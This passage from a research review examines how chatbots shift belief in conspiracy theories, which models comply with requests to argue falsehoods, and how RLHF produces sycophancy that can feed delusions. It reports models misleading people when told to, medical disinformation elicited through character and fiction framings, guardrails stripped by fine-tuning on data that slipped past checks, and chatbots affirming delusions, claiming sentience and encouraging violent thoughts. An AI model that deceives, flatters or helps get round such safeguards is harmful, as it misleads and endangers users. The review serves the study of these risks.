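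The January analysis supports this explanation. Among the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points with the retrained model, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 with the truth constraint. However, the researchers could not assign accuracy at random. Some theories have more true facts that seem to support them, which may make them easier to defend.

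Paltering may not explain all of the 4.6 points either. The constrained model made about 12 checkable claims per bunking conversation, and 5.9% of them were false, or about seven false claims in every ten conversations. An AI fact-checker will also miss some errors.

The researchers describe the constraint as a proof of concept, because anyone promoting conspiracy theories can leave the instruction out of the prompt. When the constraint works, it also makes fact-checking harder, because fact-checkers can flag an invented laboratory result, but a misleading selection of genuine results contains no single statement to correct.

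### Four newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and its guardrails might have been unusually weak. The fourth experiment, with the remaining 1,272 participants, tested four newer models with their standard guardrails, again using prompts that permitted lying. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 all raised belief when told to bunk and lowered it when told to debunk.

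OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories. People assigned to hear it argue for a theory ended up believing that theory 14 points less. The same model lowered belief by about as much when told to debunk theories for committed believers, although the two experiments recruited different kinds of people. An operator's instruction to mislead can therefore backfire if the model's training is strong enough to override it.

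The other three models complied, so GPT-5.2's refusals must come from something specific to how OpenAI built or trained it, not simply from newer models being more capable. But the experiment tested only one way of asking, so it cannot rule out that GPT-5.2 would cooperate if someone worded the request differently or hid its purpose.

#### What people would say in public

Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts, to see whether the conversations affected what they would say in public. Debunking had a large positive effect on the posts, while bunking had little. People who had become more confident in a theory were apparently not much more inclined to promote it.

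One possible reason is reputation. Someone who privately gives a theory a 70% chance of being true may still hesitate to endorse it in front of friends, and may feel more comfortable repeating a correction. If so, AI-induced conspiracy beliefs would spread from person to person less than the changes in private belief suggest. But the posts were an exercise, and nobody's real followers saw them. Beliefs that people keep to themselves can also affect how they vote or whether they accept a vaccine.

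### Whether the truth has an advantage

When the models could lie, Costello and colleagues found that debunking a conspiracy theory did not consistently shift average belief more than promoting it. But debunking produced more very large changes in belief and had more effect on public posts. A persuader might care more about these outcomes than about the average, since someone who gives up a theory entirely may stop acting on it.

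The success of the corrections is weaker evidence for a truth advantage than it seems. The researchers corrected people who had heard the case for their theory, but did not test whether people who had heard the case against it could then be misled. A second chatbot might have undone the debunking just as thoroughly, especially if the researchers had first told people that the debunking chatbot was deceptive. The corrections may therefore have worked more because they came last, or because they followed an admission of deception, than because they were true.

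The main limit of the experiments is that all the participants were undecided. Moving someone from 55 to 69 makes a theory seem more likely to them, but entrenching a belief means raising their confidence in something they already believed. The experiments therefore do not show that a chatbot can make committed believers more certain or convert people who firmly reject a theory.

In the January analysis, participants in the first three experiments who scored higher on a general questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs responded less to debunking, relative to bunking. This is only a hint about people who are more inclined to believe, because these participants were also undecided about the theory they discussed. Someone can be generally suspicious of powerful groups without being committed to a particular claim.

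#### Questions with a known answer

A truth advantage might depend on how confident people are at the start. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers, one of them correct. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence, then discussed five with an advisor that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

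In the last of these conversations, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, so it argued for the truth if the participant had been wrong and for a falsehood if they had been right.

In the first two experiments, participants had felt very unsure about the final question, with an average confidence of just over 20%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. In the first experiment, it persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and true answers 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

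The fourth experiment used questions on which participants had been about 90% confident. Some had a human advisor, another participant whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. Others had GPT-5. Taking both kinds of advisor together, there was a clear truth advantage:

| Advisor | Success when arguing for the truth | Success when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
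| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

The difference for GPT-5 alone was not quite statistically significant. It looks smaller than the difference for humans, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Even so, GPT-5 talked 63% of people out of a correct answer they had been confident about, nearly twice the human rate.

The human advisors had also answered the questions themselves. When they defended a false answer after choosing the true one, they succeeded only 26% of the time. They may have done so badly with falsehoods because they struggled to argue convincingly for something they thought was wrong. A model that can produce a fluent case for either side would have less of this difficulty.

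The arguments seem to create the truth advantage. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message naming one answer as correct. Among people who never learned the right answers, true messages succeeded 25% of the time and false ones 32%. When the model could argue for its answer, the figures were 81% and 48%. This comparison is less clean than the one in the fourth experiment, because each advisor was either right throughout these conversations or wrong throughout them. But if true answers had simply been more plausible, true messages should have succeeded more often than false ones even without a conversation.

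If these results carry over to conspiracy theories, undecided people are the group least likely to show a truth advantage. People who confidently reject a false theory might resist bunking better than confident believers resist debunking. However, conspiracy theories differ from probability questions in an important way, because people can work out why an answer to a probability question is wrong but can't tell by reasoning alone whether a chatbot has invented a document.

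#### Losing trust in a misleading chatbot

People might learn to distrust a chatbot that often misleads them. Jones and colleagues tested this by varying how often the chatbot was right before the final conversation. Among participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation, GPT-4.5 persuaded 95% in the final conversation if it had been right four times in a row, and 61% if it had been wrong four times.

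Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Participants reported that the unreliable advisor had made more errors than the reliable one, but they were no less likely to follow it. Most people who discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot will never be shown the correct answers, so a chatbot could mislead them repeatedly and keep its influence.

### Which models agree to argue for falsehoods

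A model can mislead people for an operator only if it complies with the request. To check whether models complied, Costello and colleagues used the automated judge from the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts*. APE measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether anyone would believe it.

The test needs no human participants. One model is told to argue for a statement, a second plays a person who doubts it, and a third labels each of the first model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not. The statements range from harmless opinions to calls for murder and torture, so the test can cover topics on which it would be unethical to persuade real people. The labels matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time, but only 77% on the most harmful topics.

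In 2025, nearly every model the researchers tested would argue for conspiracy theories, though a few, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, refused to argue for some of them. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with seriously harmful acts, but when the researchers told it to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases.

FAR.AI shared these results with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts to persuade. The disclosure may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

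A retest in February 2026 found less progress on conspiracy theories than on extreme topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for extreme harm. On conspiracy theories and on statements about undermining human control of AI, the models refused only 15 to 20% of the time, up from about zero for earlier models.

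Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including the extreme ones. On the extreme topics, it attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when its reasoning before answering was set to low, and 25% when it was set to high. The GPT and Claude models stayed near zero at both settings.

GPT-5.2's refusals in the fourth bunking experiment may not be due only to a sharp change from GPT-5.1, because the two tests used different prompts. The APE prompt instructs a model to be very persuasive, while the bunking prompt also permits it to lie, which could itself make a refusal more likely.

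#### False health claims and bad arguments

Models also differ widely in tests with other kinds of falsehood. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) asked six public chatbots for false health content in November 2025. The topics included claims that vaccines cause autism and that genetically modified foods are a tool of population control. Each chatbot received 30 direct requests, 30 disguised through the use of a character and 30 presented as fiction. The table gives the share of requests that produced a false claim presented as fact, without a correction or disclaimer.

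| Chatbot | Direct request | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

Gemini would have looked completely safe if tested only with direct requests. Microsoft's Copilot did much worse than ChatGPT although both ran on closely related OpenAI models, so the company that deploys a model may matter as well as the one that trains it. Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023, which shows that safeguards can get worse when a product changes.

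GPT-5.1 wrote no false health content, but it argued for most of the conspiracy theories in the APE test. This may be because companies train their models more carefully on medical claims, though the tests also differ in several ways. A model's good results on one kind of falsehood are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle another.

*DeflectBench* (2026) asks newer models for arguments that contain logical fallacies. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always refused or labelled its answer as fallacious. GPT-5.5 complied without such a warning more than 40 times as often as Claude, and two other models almost never refused. OpenAI's models therefore do not lead on every test of this kind, even though GPT-5.2 was the only one of the four newer models that mostly refused to bunk. Compliance is less worrying here than in the bunking experiments, because a request for a fallacious argument can have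 a legitimate purpose, such as teaching people to recognise fallacies.

#### Models without effective guardrails

People refused by the leading commercial models can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a five-week course project, Begmuratov (2026) ran part of the APE test on four open-weight models and found that they argued for conspiracy theories 85 to 100% of the time. Safety training in small models also worked less well in Uzbek than in English, so English-language tests may overstate how safe models are in other countries.

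People can also remove a commercial model's guardrails. Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's by retraining it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using data that got past the company's checks. GPT-4o had refused between 9% and 39% of requests to argue for extreme harm, depending on the topic. After the retraining, it refused at most 2%.

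## Chatbots that agree with their users

In most chatbot conversations, no propagandist or researcher has written the system prompt, so the response to a user's question or suspicion depends on how the model behaves by default. If it tends to agree with users, it may entrench a false belief even though nobody set out to persuade anyone.

### How training produces agreement

Part of the cause lies with the people whose judgments shape the models. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing records of which answers people preferred, and found that they were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human judgments.)

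Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. Training favours answers with a high score, called the reward, but penalises moving too far from the original model. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. The ideal result of this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the training pushes toward the reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

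Now take a user who states a false belief. If every agreeing answer gets one score and every correcting answer gets another, the formula simplifies to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (raters' odds of preferring agreement)^β

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model agrees with 30% of false statements and that raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). If β is 1, the trained model agrees 39% of the time. If β is 5, it agrees 76% of the time, although the raters are no more biased. With β still at 5, a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow least on questions where the model is already sure of the answer whatever the user thinks. The trained model should then be less likely to agree with a user about a famous hoax than about an obscure or recent false theory.

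In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. When training optimises strongly for high scores, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the rest, so agreement may increase even if corrections score better on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. They also derived a penalty for agreement, subtracted from the reward, that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

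The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a shift towards sycophancy can get through testing. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, which could not reveal a fault that makes people like a model more. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

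### How much the models agree

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but ordinary models are sycophantic too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, for social sycophancy, their term for affirming the user's actions and self-image. A model can do this even while rejecting what the user literally says. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts their statement but affirms their action.

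On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. A forum's verdict isn't the truth about a quarrel, but random disagreement would not all run in the writer's favour. (The researchers chose only posts with a verdict against the writer, so any error in those verdicts also runs one way and may inflate the figure.)

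Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions and with system prompts that told it to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The table shows how often the model accepted the assumptions in a user's message, how often it cleared both sides of the same conflict when each told its own story, and how often its final answer was correct after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The last column gives its score on general knowledge questions that included no user opinion.

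| Instruction | Accepted the user's assumptions | Cleared both sides | Correct after pressure | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 50% | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The instructions hardly affected the model's accuracy when it wasn't under pressure, but they did affect whether it kept its correct answers under pressure. Without instructions, it also agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral.

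Sycophancy depends heavily on the kind of pressure a user applies. In another of Naveed and Fain's tests, the user just asked whether the model was sure, and even the strongly sycophantic version switched to a wrong answer only 15% of the time. Citing sources seems to be more effective than expressing doubt. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes tests of older models on mathematical and medical questions, in which objections that cited sources were the most likely to make a model adopt a false answer. This is worrying for conversations about conspiracy theories, since committed believers often have sources to cite.

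Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Neither their study nor Naveed and Fain's covers the strongest models of late 2026.

#### Conspiracy theories and propaganda

A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel may still contradict them about the Holocaust. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) report asking seven chatbot set-ups about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. They posed as a casually curious user, and some of their questions assumed the theory was true, such as why the CIA killed President Kennedy. Safeguards differed markedly between chatbots and between theories. Companies seemed to have taken most care over racism, national traumas such as the September 11 attacks, and well-established political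 issues.

FitzGerald and colleagues also cite mixed results on propaganda. In one study, ChatGPT was surprisingly good at recognising and answering conspiracy narratives about COVID-19, the Holocaust and Russia's war against Ukraine when researchers wrote in English, but less so in Ukrainian. Other researchers found chatbots repeating Russian disinformation about the war. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the results are mainly evidence that default behaviour can be selective. Companies can train models to reject well-known falsehoods but can't anticipate every user's private suspicions.

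Chatbots may agree with users in a subtler way on politics. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, documents a pattern of chatbots adopting the framing of a user's political views, which they could do without stating anything false.

### What agreement does to people

The main experiments on sycophancy did not ask people about conspiracy theories, and most of them measured something other than false belief.

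*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, that measured how extreme people's political attitudes were and how certain they felt about them. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, a second with one told to challenge them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

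Iyer reports that, compared with the control group, attitudes became 2.7 percentage points more extreme after the agreeable conversations and 2.3 points less extreme after the disagreeable ones. Certainty rose by 4.0 points after the agreeable conversations. These effects are small, and a person can hold a more extreme view on gun control without believing anything false. GPT-4o without special instructions, the condition closest to ordinary use, did not significantly increase extremity.

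The third experiment tried to separate the effects of a chatbot's facts from those of its approval. In it, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots provided facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots provided facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

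Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people's belief that they were in the right in a conflict. In two experiments with 1,605 participants, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right than those who talked to the other, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger. Neither the reply's style, warm or neutral, nor whether people thought a human had written it made a significant difference.

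In the imagined conflicts, the sycophantic replies moved people away from the majority verdict. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the experiment cannot show whether people came to believe something false. In an exploratory analysis in the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People may have felt more justified partly because they heard less of the other person's side.

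#### The choice of comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that did not flatter people. Like the chemtrails study, theirs had no neutral group, so it cannot show how much the sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence and how much the other lowered it.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 participants 10 decision tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting a company's earnings or choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after a short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had either an ordinary prompt or one that made it more sycophantic. The researchers measured polarisation, the gap between the final choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions.

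The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. The more sycophantic prompt raised the supportive share to 77% and weakened this useful effect, leaving no significant difference in polarisation in either direction compared with deciding alone.

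The likely explanation is that more than a third of the points the ordinary chatbot raised still went against the user's leaning, and people are more likely to have overlooked those points. The chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect on polarisation, and 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to increase it.

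People also became more certain of their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, even though the conversations tended to move them away from their first inclination. Greater certainty is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment unless the experiment also records what people are certain about.

This is the best evidence against the idea that a sycophantic chatbot must harden its users' views. But it concerns choices such as how to divide $3, on which few people have long-held convictions. Someone who has believed for years that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft has more to defend, and may steer the conversation differently. The tasks with correct answers, together with a puzzle about a hidden number rule in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), come closest to testing false belief, but neither involves a belief that people already held.

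#### Whether people want to hear agreement

If people prefer agreeable chatbots, companies have a reason to supply them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also preferred agreeable chatbots. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

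However, people may not want more sycophancy than they already get. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower for respect than the version without special instructions, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version without special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

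These results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current models, then levels off or falls. If so, competition for users would give companies little reason to make models more sycophantic, but a company that made its model much less sycophantic would lose users. The evidence that it would lose users is weaker, because Naveed and Fain's prompts changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked the way the objective version expressed disagreement.

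Naveed and Fain also measured opinions and confidence, though not false belief. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the uninstructed one, but this difference was only borderline significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A separate group of 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

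### Delusions after long conversations

These experiments involved short conversations, mostly about everyday matters. The most alarming reports concern people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months and came to believe, for example, that they had made a world-changing discovery or awakened a conscious machine. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 such cases. In the paper's theoretical model, a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user.

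Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) made the closest study of these conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers used a language model to label 391,562 messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with their own on a sample of 560.

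More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed affection or romantic interest. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs show that chatbots did affirm delusions, sometimes very enthusiastically, but not how often this happens, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. The 80% figure also does not show that sycophancy was unusually high in these conversations. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions validated the user in 78% of its replies to social questions. The two studies define their labels differently, but the similar rates suggest that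 ordinary conversations may contain nearly as much agreement and usually end without a delusion. To find out how the harmful conversations differ, researchers would need comparable logs from heavy users who stayed well.

#### The problem of cause

Individual cases usually have several possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers and falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. But she also had a fever and had gone without sleep during a week of illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his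 delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the episode itself to drugs.

Psychosis can also lead people to chatbots. Someone in the early stages may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights typing about a revelation, so the long conversations could be a symptom, a cause or both. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, concludes that no reported case has established that using AI caused a delusion, though it remains possible. A person who was already becoming ill might have recovered sooner if the chatbot had questioned their ideas, but a single case history cannot show whether they would have.

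#### The problem of frequency

Hospital records are a better starting point for estimating rates because researchers can search them without relying on volunteers. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%, or about one in 7,700) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, according to the clinical notes.

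The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. However, 17 of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be most vulnerable when an illness is beginning and still undiagnosed.

The true number of cases is probably higher, since clinicians do not always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. The study also cannot be used to estimate the risk to an average user, because it had no data on how many of the patients it counted used chatbots. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the idea that GPT-4o's sycophancy did harm, but chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it.

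In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that Bergson and colleagues quote. With 500 to 900 million weekly users, that would be roughly 350,000 to 630,000 people, many of whom may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues consider the two estimates consistent, but their similar size is little evidence of that, because OpenAI's counts possible symptoms in a single week while the other counts harm recorded over more than three years.

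Newer models may handle these conversations better. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

### Whether models persuade without instructions

A chatbot could also influence people by arguing for a position unprompted. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* with a modified version of APE, the test of whether a model attempts to persuade. They removed the instruction to persuade and presented a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, with simulated users who doubted various claims.

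By default, the model argued for plain facts in 91% of cases and for conspiracy theories in 23%. The researchers then made it more sycophantic by adjusting its internal activity as it ran, but this did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade.

That result is less reassuring than it seems, because the simulated users all doubted the claim and a sycophantic model should agree with them. The test doesn't show how such a model would respond to users who believe the claim, whose beliefs it could entrench.

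Further training had a much larger effect. Chang and colleagues trained the model on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deliberately deceptive ones. Without being told to, the model then tried to argue for conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%. Training a chatbot to sell shoes might therefore also make it more likely to try to persuade users about other things. The study used one small model and did not measure whether people would believe its arguments. The result is a reason to test larger models, but it is not evidence about the chatbots most people use.

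### Whether agreement and persuasion are the same capacity

A chatbot can agree with a user without any skill at changing minds. It needs to know only what the user thinks, whereas to debunk a theory it must work out what convinced the believer, find evidence against it and hold its position when the believer objects. On this view, sycophantic entrenchment is a separate fault from skill at persuasion, and a system that is very poor at persuading people could still entrench their beliefs often.

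Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that sycophancy is mostly reactive, appearing only after the user has revealed a view or feeling. They also argue that a model abandons its position under pressure because its training favours conversational harmony, not because the user's reasons persuaded it. This habit would make a model bad at debunking, which requires it to keep disagreeing. In Naveed and Fain's tests, changing a few lines of instructions made the same model, with the same knowledge, range from holding firm to giving in easily, so sycophancy can change while a model's abilities stay the same.

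One argument is that chatbots entrench beliefs with the same ability they use to weaken them, which is finding relevant evidence for a particular person. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme by supplying one-sided facts, and validation without facts had no detectable effect on extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery or expressions of agreement did. *Just the Facts* found that debunking also worked because of facts. A language model can supply a believer in chemtrails with patents, weather-modification programmes and real government secrets that they had never heard of, which a friend who knows nothing about the subject could not do.

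The second answer explains the experimental results better, but the two are compatible if sycophancy determines which side the model takes and persuasive capacity determines how far its arguments move the user. In that case, a more knowledgeable sycophantic model would be more dangerous, even if it agreed with users no more often. Training a model to stop siding with its users would remove one cause of entrenchment, but anyone could still use its persuasive capacity by prompting it.

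This account may not extend to the delusion cases. Its evidence comes from brief conversations about politics and practical decisions, and the comparison without facts could have missed a small effect of validation. In Moore and colleagues' logs, many of the messages were about love, friendship and the chatbot's supposed consciousness. Someone who returns every night to a companion that seems to adore them may become more certain without hearing much evidence. If so, the worst harms of agreement could come from a chatbot whose company people enjoy, even if it argues poorly.

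## What decides which way a belief moves

A chatbot that discusses a theory always shows the user a selection of the evidence, whether or not anyone has told it to persuade. How much a fact should count depends on how the speaker chose it. A supporting fact should count for a lot if the speaker picked it at random, but for very little if the speaker would have found one whether or not the theory was true. Listeners usually can't tell how the speaker chose.

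Two theoretical papers from 2026 each assume a listener who applies the odds rule perfectly, with no pride or wishful thinking, and show that such a listener can still become sure of something false. In their models, the direction in which the listener's belief moves depends on how the speaker selects evidence.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths consider a person who has seen a little evidence, forms a guess and asks a chatbot for more examples. An impartial chatbot ignores the guess and draws its examples from the world. Over many rounds, the person's confidence moves toward whichever hypothesis best matches the world. A sycophantic chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the guess were right. The person takes them for independent evidence and becomes more confident in it. But the chatbot would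 have produced the same examples if the guess were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not have moved.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a group of such people learns nothing on average. Suppose the first evidence leaves everyone 70% confident in hypothesis A and 30% in B, so 70% of them mention A to the chatbot and 30% mention B. Those who mentioned A see examples that fit A and become surer of it, while the others move toward B. These changes cancel out, so average confidence in A stays at 70%. But each person grows more certain of their first guess if the examples keep fitting it.

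They tested this on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this study, the rule was only that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sets, and its five versions chose them differently.

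| Version | How it chose the numbers | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on numbers, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction | 5.9% |

Random numbers help because a set such as 14-6-40 rules out "going up by two". Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale with random numbers and by 21 with disconfirming ones, but rose by 9.5 with confirming numbers and by 5.4 with the default chatbot. Most people in the random group still failed to find the rule, but they had learned that their first guess was wrong. In the default group, 94% failed, yet average confidence rose slightly. The confirming version misled people even though all its numbers obeyed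 the true rule.

The difference between the random and default versions is the most solid result. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be due to chance. In the random group, 16% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, but this uneven dropout is too small to explain a fivefold difference in how often people found the rule.

It is less clear that the default chatbot was being sycophantic. After 2-4-6, the obvious continuation is 8-10-12, and a language model trained to continue text might offer it regardless of what the participant had guessed. Batista and Griffiths list this tendency toward consistency as a possible cause, alongside training on human ratings. Training a model to agree less would not stop it from continuing patterns, so the cause matters for any fix. Flattery does not seem to have kept people from finding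 the rule, since participants did no worse with the version that praised them than with the default.

People can recover from a one-sided search if someone tells them when they are wrong. In Wason's original experiment, participants made up sets of numbers to test their guesses about a rule, and most of the sets fitted the guess. Only 6 of 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, but they could continue after a wrong answer, and 21 found the rule within the 45 minutes allowed, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026). The same paper notes that looking for examples that fit a guess is not always a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, some of those examples will break the rule and expose the error.

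### A chatbot that chooses among facts

The number puzzle leaves out an important feature of real arguments, which is that the world keeps producing facts that count against a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra and colleagues, includes them. In its model, a user is unsure about a claim that is in fact false, such as that vaccines are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

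1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% confident in the claim voices it 70% of the time and speaks against it the other 30%.
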